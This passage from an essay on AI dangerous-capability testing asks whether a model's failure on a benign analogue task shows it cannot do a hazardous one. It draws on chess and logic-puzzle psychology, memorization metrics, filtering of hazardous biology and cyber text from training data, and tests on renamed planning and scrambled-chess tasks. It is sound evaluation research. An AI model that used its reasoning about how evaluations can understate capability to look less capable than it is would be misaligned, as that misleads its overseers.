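Suppose someone spoils every batch of yoghurt they make and has never read about brewing or tried it. Yoghurt and beer both require clean equipment and careful temperature control, so this person would probably spoil a batch of beer too. They can't brew from memory, so r in the earlier calculation is close to zero.

To reason about a model in the same way, a tester would have to establish that the model is a beginner at the target task. The direct way is to pretest it on that task, but the tester chose the analogue to avoid doing that.

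As a simpler check, Gick and Holyoak asked students afterwards whether they had already known the solution to the tumour puzzle, and in each of two experiments they discarded the data of one student who had. Asking a model is less useful because it may refuse to discuss the hazard, and its weights contain no list of the texts it was trained on. The counterpart of a control group would be a second model trained in the same way but without the text about the hazard, and normally only a developer could afford to train that model.

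### Experienced people can mislead a tester too

An experienced brewer can spoil yoghurt and still brew well, just as a cook who knows beef Wellington by heart can fail at an unfamiliar dish. Experiments on chess players show how much an unfamiliar task can mislead a tester about such a person's skill.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds at a time and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces placed at random. The table gives the average number of pieces each player put on the right square at the first attempt, for boards with about 25 pieces. The random-board figures come from Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, who read them off the original graph.

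| Player | Real positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2.0 |
| Good amateur | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3.0 |

The beginner's scores suggest that the two kinds of board are about equally hard for someone with little chess experience. A tester who used scores on the random boards to predict scores on the real ones would be off by about one piece for the beginner and about 14 for the master, and would rank the three players in the wrong order.

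Chase and Simon tested only three players, and their finding that the master's advantage disappeared completely on random boards turned out to be unusual. Gobet and Simon compared 13 experiments, including that one, and found that the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest in the other 12. The advantage was small, at roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions. Some of what strong players know transfers to random boards, so a large enough experiment using them would rank the players correctly, but it would greatly understate how much better the masters are on real positions.

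In a further set of nine positions, the master recognized four. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the ones he didn't recognize, so he wasn't simply remembering whole games. Chase and Simon attribute this to long practice, which had taught him many common groupings of pieces, each of which he could take in as one unit. Prior exposure can therefore help a great deal on a task the learner has never seen in exactly that form. This makes the recall and general-skill routes less distinct than the two-route calculation implies.

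### A logic puzzle in two versions

Memory for chess positions is a narrow ability, but prior exposure seems to matter in reasoning as well. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In early experiments, 4% of people chose exactly those two cards, and 46% chose A and 2.

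The difficulty is well established. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017), a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments, reports that the typical mistake is to overlook a card that could prove the rule false.

In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. The correct choices are the beer drinker and the underage person, which match the A and the 7. According to Nautilus, 75% of the participants got it right.

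If the people in the two sets of experiments were comparable, at least 71 in every 100 would fail the abstract version, with letters and numbers, but pass the bar version. That is 74% of those who fail the abstract version. A tester who used the abstract version as a stand-in would start with a 75% estimate that a person could pass the bar version. Seeing the person fail the stand-in could lower that estimate no further than 74%, so the failure would be almost no evidence that the person couldn't pass the bar version.

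Griggs and Cox thought that realistic content helps when it reminds people of the answer from their own experience. Their best evidence may be a failure to replicate. Earlier researchers had improved British participants' performance with a rule about postage, at a time when unsealed letters cost less to send in Britain. Griggs and Cox gave Americans a postage version and saw no such improvement, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. The logic and the subject were the same, so the most likely explanation is that the Americans had no experience of such a rule.

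Memory is probably only part of the explanation. In the bar version, people look for rule-breakers instead of testing whether a rule is true, and that change also helps. Some psychologists credit an evolved ability to detect cheating. The teaching site InThinking describes another experiment, in which nearly 70% of participants succeeded when they imagined themselves as department store managers checking that large purchases had been approved. Presumably few of them had managed a store, so if memory helped, they were remembering similar rules from elsewhere.

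### What is different about a model

The safety of this inference depends on the learner's prior exposure to the target task, not on whether the learner is human. The inference is risky for a chess master and fairly safe for a beginner, and it would be about as safe for a model with no prior exposure to the target. With models, it is difficult to know whether they have had that exposure.

Most people have studied only a few fields in depth, and their experience leaves traces such as a degree, a job or years of practice. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that a high level of chess skill takes about 10,000 hours. A researcher can easily find people with no background in microbiology. But developers pretrain large language models on text from almost every field, so a tester can't assume a model is a beginner at any hazard people have written about at length.

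People also tend to acquire recall and general skill together. A microbiologist who knows one difficult procedure by heart has usually carried out many others and would probably pass a close analogue. In the two-route calculation, failing the analogue therefore also makes recall less likely. A model can absorb a description of a procedure without having practised a similar one, so its recall may be less closely linked to its general skill, though the experiments on people can't show whether it is.

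A model's wide reading could also count against the objection. The review *Transfer* reports that in Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiments, people transferred what they had learned better after seeing several examples with different surface details, but stating the general principle or adding a diagram did not help. The students in their 1980 experiments had read one story about a fortress. A model may have read thousands of accounts of procedures with the same structure, and if it learned that structure from them, it would be more likely than the students to apply its knowledge to an analogue. It would also be more likely to have already read something close to the analogue.

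Outside evaluators rarely have access to a model's full training data. A developer can search that data for an account of the hazardous procedure, but finding none wouldn't prove that the model is a beginner. The chess master did almost as well on games he didn't recognize as on those he recognized, and a model that has read enough closely related text might have a similar advantage on a procedure that its training data never describe in full.

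## Have models absorbed hazardous text, and how much does it add to what they can do?

Most research on memorization in language models has looked for recitation, because it grew out of worries about copyright and leaked personal data. The researcher gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. But a model can recall a hazardous procedure without being able to recite any account of it, much as someone who has read forty bread recipes can usually bake a loaf without being able to recite one. The danger is the same if the model has pieced the procedure together from many differently worded accounts, because a user who wants help with it doesn't care whose wording the model uses.

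A recitation test can miss this kind of knowledge entirely, and it can also report memorization where there is none. A model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may only be using a common placeholder name, even if that exact sentence was in its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give this example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* and propose a check. They compare a continuation's probability after its own beginning with its average probability after other beginnings drawn at random from the training data. If the two are close, the continuation is just common text. In the largest models of two open families, Llama and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the usual test counts as memorized were common text.

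### Memory as a difference between two models

A more rigorous measure, counterfactual memorization, compares models that saw an item in training with models that didn't. Tiwari and colleagues take the definition from Zhang and colleagues (2023). For an item x,

mem(x) = (expected accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (expected accuracy on x of models trained without x).

The expectations are averages over many training runs, each on a different random selection of the data. Suppose models trained with a certain sentence complete it correctly 90% of the time. If models trained without it manage 85%, seeing the sentence added only 0.05 to accuracy, and general patterns in the language account for the other 0.85. If models trained without it manage only 10%, the difference is 0.80, and the models trained with the sentence have memorized it.

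This takes a lot of computation. To measure 50 passages in a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, Tiwari and colleagues had to train 50 separate models, each without one of the passages. Their simpler check, which needs less computation, agreed fairly well with the results (a correlation of 0.71), but nobody could retrain a large modern model for every passage.

Judging an inability argument also requires measuring what the hazardous literature as a whole adds, so x has to be all the text on the subject rather than a single passage. Accuracy has to be measured on questions or tasks about the hazard. If a thousand documents describe a procedure, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a counterfactual memorization near zero even though the model has learned the procedure thoroughly. A few research teams have now trained models to compare accuracy with and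 without the whole body of text.

### Repetition, size and spare capacity

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that a model recites a passage more readily if the passage occurs more often in the training data, and that larger models recite more. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that models answer a factual question more accurately when more of the training documents mention both its subject and its answer, and that larger models are better at learning rarely mentioned facts. A model is therefore more likely to recall a hazard that thousands of pages discuss than one described in a single thesis.

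*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows mathematically when one network can both develop general skill and store facts. Learning English verbs takes both, since a learner can get "jumped" from a rule but has to memorize "went".

Farné and colleagues model each training example as a random point with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden rule sets most of the labels, and a coin toss sets the remaining fraction ε, which stand for isolated facts. Nothing in the training data marks which labels are random. They measure the learner's error in applying the rule to new points and its error in recalling the coin-toss labels.

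The simplest learner, a linear classifier, cannot do well at both learning the rule and memorizing the coin-toss labels. If it found the rule exactly, it would get half the coin-toss labels wrong, because the rule doesn't predict them. Its size also limits how many labels it can memorize. When every label is a coin toss, it can store at most about two labels per weight.

Learners with far more parameters than examples can both learn a rule and memorize facts, provided they have the right structure. In one setup, one example in ten was a fact whose answer was set by coin toss, and there were about 2.2 examples per input dimension. No learner could get the error on the rule below 20.1% under those conditions. One large learner reached 20.3% at its best setting, and it could recall nearly all the facts while still doing well on the rule. Another could memorize the facts only by doing worse on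 the rule. In experiments with images, deeper networks that learned their own way of representing the data largely avoided this trade-off.

Farné and colleagues deliberately kept this model minimal and don't offer it as a description of real language, but it shows that memory and general skill can coexist in one network and that neither depends on the other. The nonlinear learners they study can fit every training label, however few examples of the rule they were trained on, so a network can recall all its facts and still do poorly on new cases.

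Much of a hazardous procedure follows from ordinary science, and a model with enough general skill could fill in those parts without having memorized them. Memory matters most for details that, like a list of coin tosses, nobody could work out.

### What the WMDP questions measure

The usual evidence that a model has absorbed text about hazards is its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazard-related knowledge. Subject experts wrote the biology questions to be harmless in themselves but close to hazardous knowledge. The topics range from the history of biological weapons to the viruses that researchers use to deliver genes.

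Each question has four options, so guessing should give 25%. However, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. A model that scores 50% on the biology part might therefore know very little biology. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions:

- In the first, they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.
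- In the second, a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options side by side. The tester measures how probable the model finds each answer on its own.

A failed experiment by the same team gives another reason for caution, since it suggests that a higher score doesn't always mean more knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite documents on hazardous biology so that they contained errors, hoping that a model trained on them would know less. In many cases the scores rose instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false text still made the model familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the questions.

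Even on a well-built version of the test, a good score is little evidence of practical know-how, and it can't be used to tell whether the model read about the hazard or worked out the answer from general biology. Telling these apart requires comparing the model with one that never read the hazardous material.

### Training the same model without the hazardous literature

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific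 and instructional text. They repeated a small part of the remaining text so that both models trained on the same amount.

The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the fill-in questions, but their general ability hardly changed. The team tested general ability with school and college biology questions, exam questions in 53 subjects outside biology, and several tests of common sense and reading.

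They also made an open-book test by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They told it to make the questions hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question.

The filtered models could have scored low on the fill-in questions because they lacked the facts, or because filtering had damaged their ability to read and reason about biology. Such damage should also have made them do badly on the general tests and when given the abstract, but they did not do badly on either. They were missing knowledge that the unfiltered model had picked up from its training data.

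In the two-route calculation, filtering lowered r, the chance of recall, and left g, the chance of general skill, about the same. If a tester gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same benign analogue, they would probably get similar scores, even though the unfiltered model had learned far more about the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run that test, but their results show that two models can have similar general skill and differ greatly in what they know about a particular danger, which makes the recall objection more than a theoretical possibility.

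The abstract made each question in the open-book test trivial, so success shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a paragraph, but not that it could follow a long procedure if someone supplied one.

The filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology. In a milder version, a trained classifier reviewed the documents that the word list had flagged in the final phase and cleared nearly half of them, so only 5.0% of the documents in that phase were discarded. The difference between the models therefore probably overstates what the hazardous text alone contributes.

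A filtered model with a search tool could look up some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may add little for a malicious user, who could run the same search without the model. This argument is strongest for simple look-up and weaker when the user needs help understanding the results.

### Larger models gain more from exposure

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were all the same size, and small by current standards. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see whether size changes the effect of filtering. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical text while keeping biology.

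The researchers filtered the training data in two ways. Document filtering dropped whole documents that a classifier judged to be medical. The more thorough form of token filtering kept the documents but replaced the medical words with a blank marker. To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of their training computing power after document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth after token filtering. With both methods, the gap grew as the models got larger.

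The ratio of 7,000 measures only how well a model predicts text, but tests closer to medical practice point in the same direction. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. When they answered ordinary health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

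The contrast between 30 and 7,000 suggests that models learn a good deal from short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had picked up some basic French from English documents that quoted French sentences. Even if a developer finds no complete account of a hazardous procedure in the training data, the relevant facts may be scattered across documents that no one would call hazardous.

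In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported the same effect of model size in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences instead of prose. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

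In one of their tests, models predicted which mutations help or harm a protein. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Rise for unfiltered models | Rise for models trained without viral proteins | Share of the rise that remained |
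|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they got larger, so some of what they learned from other data transferred. But nearly two-thirds of the improvement depended on having seen viral proteins in training. In the smaller models, the effect of this exposure on the test was too small to distinguish from noise. Measuring the effect in a small model would therefore underestimate it in a large one.

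The averages also hide large differences between virus families and between kinds of prediction. In the largest model, most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. For some other families, removing the viral data made almost no difference. Filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of whether a protein stays stable, probably because stability follows rules that the model can learn from any protein. The loss was under 3 percentage points at every model size on another test, which involved predicting which parts of a protein touch. In effect, Maiwald and colleagues found that exposure adds most where a model can't rely on general rules, so a tester could learn little about a particular target task from a single figure for "biology".

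All these models are tiny compared with frontier models. If the trend continues, text about a hazard adds more to a frontier model than to any model in these experiments. But a sufficiently capable model might work out much of what it had never read, and the gap between models trained with and without the text would then start to close.

### A smaller effect on hacking

A much larger model gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, at least for computer security. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about 3 trillion parameters. To limit misuse, the company removed cyber-related material from its training but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company then tested how well this model and a similar version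 trained with the cyber material could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The filtered version scored 81.0%, and the other scored 90.5%.

The model lost only about a tenth of its score, which suggests that most of its performance came from general programming skill. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary debugging, and a model that can run code can test its ideas immediately. On the fill-in questions in *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could not rely on general skill or test their answers, so they had to guess any fact they didn't know.

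The small drop could also have another explanation. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses more selective text, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. If the web text used in pretraining still contained articles about hacking, the filtered version had already learned from them, and the comparison shows only what the later, more concentrated material added.

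The test may also have been too easy to reveal the full difference. The unfiltered model succeeded about nine times in ten, which left little room for it to show an advantage. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the filtered model failed twice as often (19.0% against 9.5%).

Even so, the contrast with biology matters for anyone who relies on a benign analogue. If a hazardous task depends mostly on general skill, few models will be able to do it by recall alone, and failing a well-matched analogue is good evidence that a model can't do it. The recall objection is strongest for hazards that depend on specific published facts that are hard to work out. In any case, Kimi K3.1 Pro's result doesn't support a claim of inability, because the filtered model still succeeded at most of the test and did better than its predecessor.

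### What outsiders can find out

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic filtering of their training data for safety. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked that the filtering worked. Moonshot went a little further in its announcement, naming the kind of material and giving its effect on one score.

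An outsider can't fill the gap by searching the training data, because even developers that publish a model's weights often keep the data private. Moonshot released the weights and code of the earlier Kimi K3 and described how it collected the training data, but did not release the data itself, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Tiwari and colleagues' check doesn't solve the problem either, because it needs samples from the training data and the exact probability the model gives to each word. It also applies only to passages that the researcher already knows were in the data.

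Developers have a legitimate reason to hold some of this back. A full list of the documents a company considered too dangerous to train on would show the people it is trying to stop which documents to look for. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents they filtered out. A company could still disclose the share of documents it removed, the stages of training at which it filtered, and the model's scores before and after filtering.

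Without such figures, an outside tester has to guess r, and the guess can matter more than the test. Suppose the tester thinks the developer is equally likely to have removed the literature on a hazard or left it in, and would put r at 0.05 if it was removed and 0.5 if it wasn't, for an average of 0.275. If recall and general skill are independent, the tester's estimate that the model can do the target task will still be 0.275 after the model fails a perfect test of the analogue. Someone at the developer who knew whether the literature had been removed could instead estimate 0.05 or 0.5 after the same failure.

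## How much worse do models do on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks?

The recall objection matters only if models do much better on familiar tasks than on equally hard new ones. Nobody can measure this exposure advantage on hazardous tasks without giving models those tasks, but researchers have measured it in arithmetic, planning and chess. Most of them take a task that the internet covers thoroughly and change it so that the same method still works.

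### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven pairs of tasks. One task in each pair followed the usual rules and the other followed changed rules, but the same reasoning would solve both. In one pair, the models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in other bases. For example, 27 plus 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7 plus 5 makes one nine and three over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the base-10 sums right and 38.6% of the base-9 sums.

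To check whether GPT-4 was following the instruction to use base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9. It got 90% of these easier questions right.

Sums in unusual bases might also be harder in themselves. Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 answers have more digits on average and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. But GPT-4 did better in base 16 (74.0%) than in base 11 (56.5%), although base 16 has more digit symbols to keep track of. Programmers often use base 16 and hardly anyone uses base 11, so exposure explains that result better than difficulty does.

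Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt closed most of the gap. GPT-4 then got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right, compared with 99.9% in base 10. A tester who concluded from the results without examples that GPT-4 couldn't add in base 9 would have been wrong.

In another pair, GPT-4 judged whether short chess openings were legal. It was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position, but only 53.6% of the time, close to guessing, after the researchers swapped the knights and bishops. Even so, models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too, so some skill transferred.

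These figures are history, since GPT-4 came out in early 2023 and didn't reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do.

### Planning problems with the names removed

A planning problem describes a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised in 2026 to cover newer models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight settings from a planning competition. The settings include Blocksworld, where the solver restacks blocks, and Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some problems were very large, with up to 477 blocks or plans of over 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a checking program accepted only plans that worked.

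No model could have memorized solutions to these problems, because they were new, but a model could have read a great deal about their settings. Corrêa and colleagues therefore made a second copy of every problem, replacing the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. Driving a truck to Paris became an unreadable instruction, but each action kept the same requirements and effects. Ordinary planning programs ignore the meaning of names, so renaming doesn't affect them. The best of the three planning programs they ran solved 234 problems.

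| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Relative fall | Share of failures on renamed problems that it solved under ordinary names (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the others. GPT-5 failed 208 of the renamed problems. It solved 53 more problems with ordinary names than with random ones, so at least 53 of the 208 failures (25%) were on problems it solved in their familiar form.

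A tester who saw only the renamed problems would have recorded 360 straight failures for GPT-4.1. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's method requires 299 to rule out a success rate of 1%, so the tester would have correctly ruled out that rate for renamed problems. But GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the same problems, or 5.6%, when the names were readable, so the conclusion would have been wrong for ordinary problems.

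GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed problems, but its failures on them were the least misleading in the table because it could solve few of the ordinary problems either. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 could solve around half of the ordinary problems, and about a quarter of their failures on the renamed ones were misleading. At least in planning, an unfamiliar stand-in is most likely to mislead a tester when the model is moderately good at the familiar task.

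The drop also varied widely between settings, which the totals don't show. In Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, DeepSeek-R1 solved 38 problems with the original names and 34 with the new ones. In Blocksworld it fell from 19 to 3, and in Sokoban from 10 to zero. A tester using renamed Spanner as the stand-in would have seen little change, but renamed Sokoban would have led them to conclude that the model couldn't solve such problems at all.

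Gemini 3 Pro did better on the renamed version of Blocksworld, solving 39 problems compared with 35 under the ordinary names. The models had only one attempt at each problem, so a difference of four could easily be luck. The same caution applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro's total, which fell by only 14.

Renaming did not always make a problem unfamiliar. The Gemini models' reasoning can be inspected, and it shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original setting, for example by inferring that a grid with things to push had to be Sokoban. It recognized four of the eight settings (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never the other four. The small overall drop in its score might therefore understate the exposure advantage. However, it lost seven problems across the settings it recognized and seven across those it didn't, which is hard to explain if recognition kept its score up.

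Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for much longer about the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. With a lower limit, the measured gap would probably have been larger.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

The effect of limiting a model's reasoning is clearer in chess. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions, 500 of each of these kinds:

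- openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
- positions that arise after each side has made ten random legal moves, and that don't appear in the database
- scrambled boards, on which a program has placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random

The researchers could not see the models' training data, but it very likely covers well-known openings far better than scrambled boards. The design resembles the experiments on human chess memory, except that the models had to choose a move instead of rebuilding the position.

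A chess engine then measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move loses the game at once, so it counted as a loss of 1,000. Each cell in the table shows the share of illegal moves, with the average loss in brackets.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Openings | After random moves | Scrambled boards |
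|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lowest | 0.2% (14) | 8.2% (207) | 51.6% (729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lowest | 2.2% (35) | 17.0% (434) | 72.0% (830) |
| GPT-5 | Lowest | 3.0% (56) | 21.0% (441) | 65.0% (838) |
| GPT-5 | Moderate | 0% (9) | 0% (70) | 12.4% (287) |

The GPT-5 rows use the moves it gave as pairs of squares, such as e2e4, and the other rows use standard chess notation, so small differences between companies mean little. The differences between kinds of position are large. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 gave illegal moves on 3% of the openings and 65% of the scrambled boards, and even its legal moves on the scrambled boards were no better than random ones.

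Gemini 3 Flash makes a legal move in 99.8% of standard openings but fails to do so about half the time on scrambled boards. A tester who used scrambled boards as a stand-in would therefore underestimate how well the model plays legal moves in standard openings.

A good part of what looked like Claude's ignorance of the rules came from a limit on the length of its answers. Anthropic's interface requires such a limit, which Pleiss and colleagues set at 1,024 tokens. They asked for a move and a short justification in a fixed format, but Claude often began by reasoning in ordinary text, and it reached the limit on 200 of the 500 scrambled boards. The researchers counted any answer without a legal move as an illegal move. Leaving out the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on scrambled boards from 72.0% to 54.3%, though the remaining 300 boards may not be typical.

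Besides being less familiar, the scrambled boards had the player to move in check far more often than the openings did (54% versus 0.4%). A player in check must respond to it immediately, so a careless move is much more likely to be illegal. Positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scrambled boards, depending on the model. When the player was not in check, illegal moves were still more common on scrambled boards than after random moves, but the difference was smaller. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the rate was 32.7% after random moves and 51.7% on scrambled boards.

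Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary familiarity without also varying the pieces, the structure and the tactics, and that they had no human players for comparison. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself and never saw human games, also did much better on some types of position than others. Its average loss ranged from about 4 on its best type to 54 on its worst, so difficulty probably accounts for part of the models' decline.

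They put more weight on the illegal moves than on the quality of play, because the rules are the same on every board. In a simpler experiment they cite, human players who had to spot checks in an unfamiliar notation took longer but still erred less than 1% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that people can apply known rules to unfamiliar material, though it doesn't show how people would do on these boards.

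With reasoning raised to the moderate setting, GPT-5 played no illegal moves after random play, and its illegal-move rate on scrambled boards fell from 65% to 12.4%. It used about 17,000 tokens per scrambled board, roughly five times as many as on an opening. Reasoning reduced the average loss by 77% on openings but only 65% on scrambled boards, and Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps a model exploit what it already knows.

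The absolute figures matter more to a tester than these ratios, because an argument that a model lacks an ability depends on whether the model succeeds. With more reasoning, the difference in illegal-move rates between openings and scrambled boards shrank from 62 percentage points to about 12. A tester who used the lowest reasoning setting would have mistaken too little reasoning for a lack of skill.

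### What the gaps measure

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task measures the advantage of exposure cleanly only if the unfamiliar version is no harder in itself. Renaming a problem's terms comes close to meeting that condition, which chess can't meet. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in 40 Blocksworld problems, leaving the length of each shortest solution unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of the problems (67.5%) with no renaming and 16 (40.0%) with everything renamed. The model never refused, so the extra failures came from plans with badly formed actions or actions that the situation didn't allow. The sample was small, and they tested only this one, older model.

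Even when the logic is identical, though, renaming the terms in a task can remove useful meaning as well as cues to memorized examples. The word "stack" indicates what an action does, even to a solver that has never come across Blocksworld. People would also find it harder to plan with meaningless strings. Debnath and colleagues describe their result as an effect of how readable the vocabulary is, without attributing it to memory.

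The performance drop from renaming a planning problem may differ from the drop on a benign analogue. An analogue normally uses ordinary words, whose meanings help the model, so the renaming results probably overstate the drop in that respect. But a renamed problem keeps the exact structure of a well-known one, which Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognized, while a newly invented analogue may resemble nothing in the training data. For that reason, the renaming results could also understate the drop. The two errors may partly cancel, but no experiment described here measures by how much.

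The unfamiliar version may also demand an extra skill unrelated to the one under test. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made this argument in reply to critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. The three researchers had earlier reported that language models could solve analogy puzzles such as completing a pattern of letters. The critics set similar puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, and the models did much worse.

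If the shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n, a puzzle might change "x y l k" to "x y l w", replacing the last letter with the next one in the shuffled order. The solver must then make the same change to "b f z t", giving "b f z n". Webb and colleagues argued that GPT-4 could work out the pattern but had trouble locating letters in an unfamiliar list, because language models are bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. That version did about as well as the human participants, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

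Some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning rather than the code, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code reasoned at length before answering. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems. Still, under either explanation, GPT-4's failures on the shuffled alphabet were poor evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy, which is their main point.

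If the analogue requires counting and the target doesn't, failing the analogue is weak evidence that a model can't do the target task, whether it failed because the analogue was unfamiliar or because it can't count. The cause matters when the tester tries to repair the test. Access to code can fix a problem with counting, but it doesn't supply what the model would have learned by reading about the task.

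The cause of the gap also matters to the recall objection, because only the part due to exposure can support it. GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16, the more familiar of the two, should have been harder. This is still the best evidence that exposure explains some of the gap.

### New games in 2026

Models' results on at least one kind of unfamiliar task changed a lot during 2026. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player must work out the rules by trying things. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while the best of the leading models scored 0.37%.

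The scoring penalizes extra actions heavily. For each level, it divides the number of actions a skilled human beginner needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the model used many extra actions or that it failed levels.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, a result Mowshowitz covered in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

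Scores are higher still when the setup is adapted to the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapted setup that also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also with an adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

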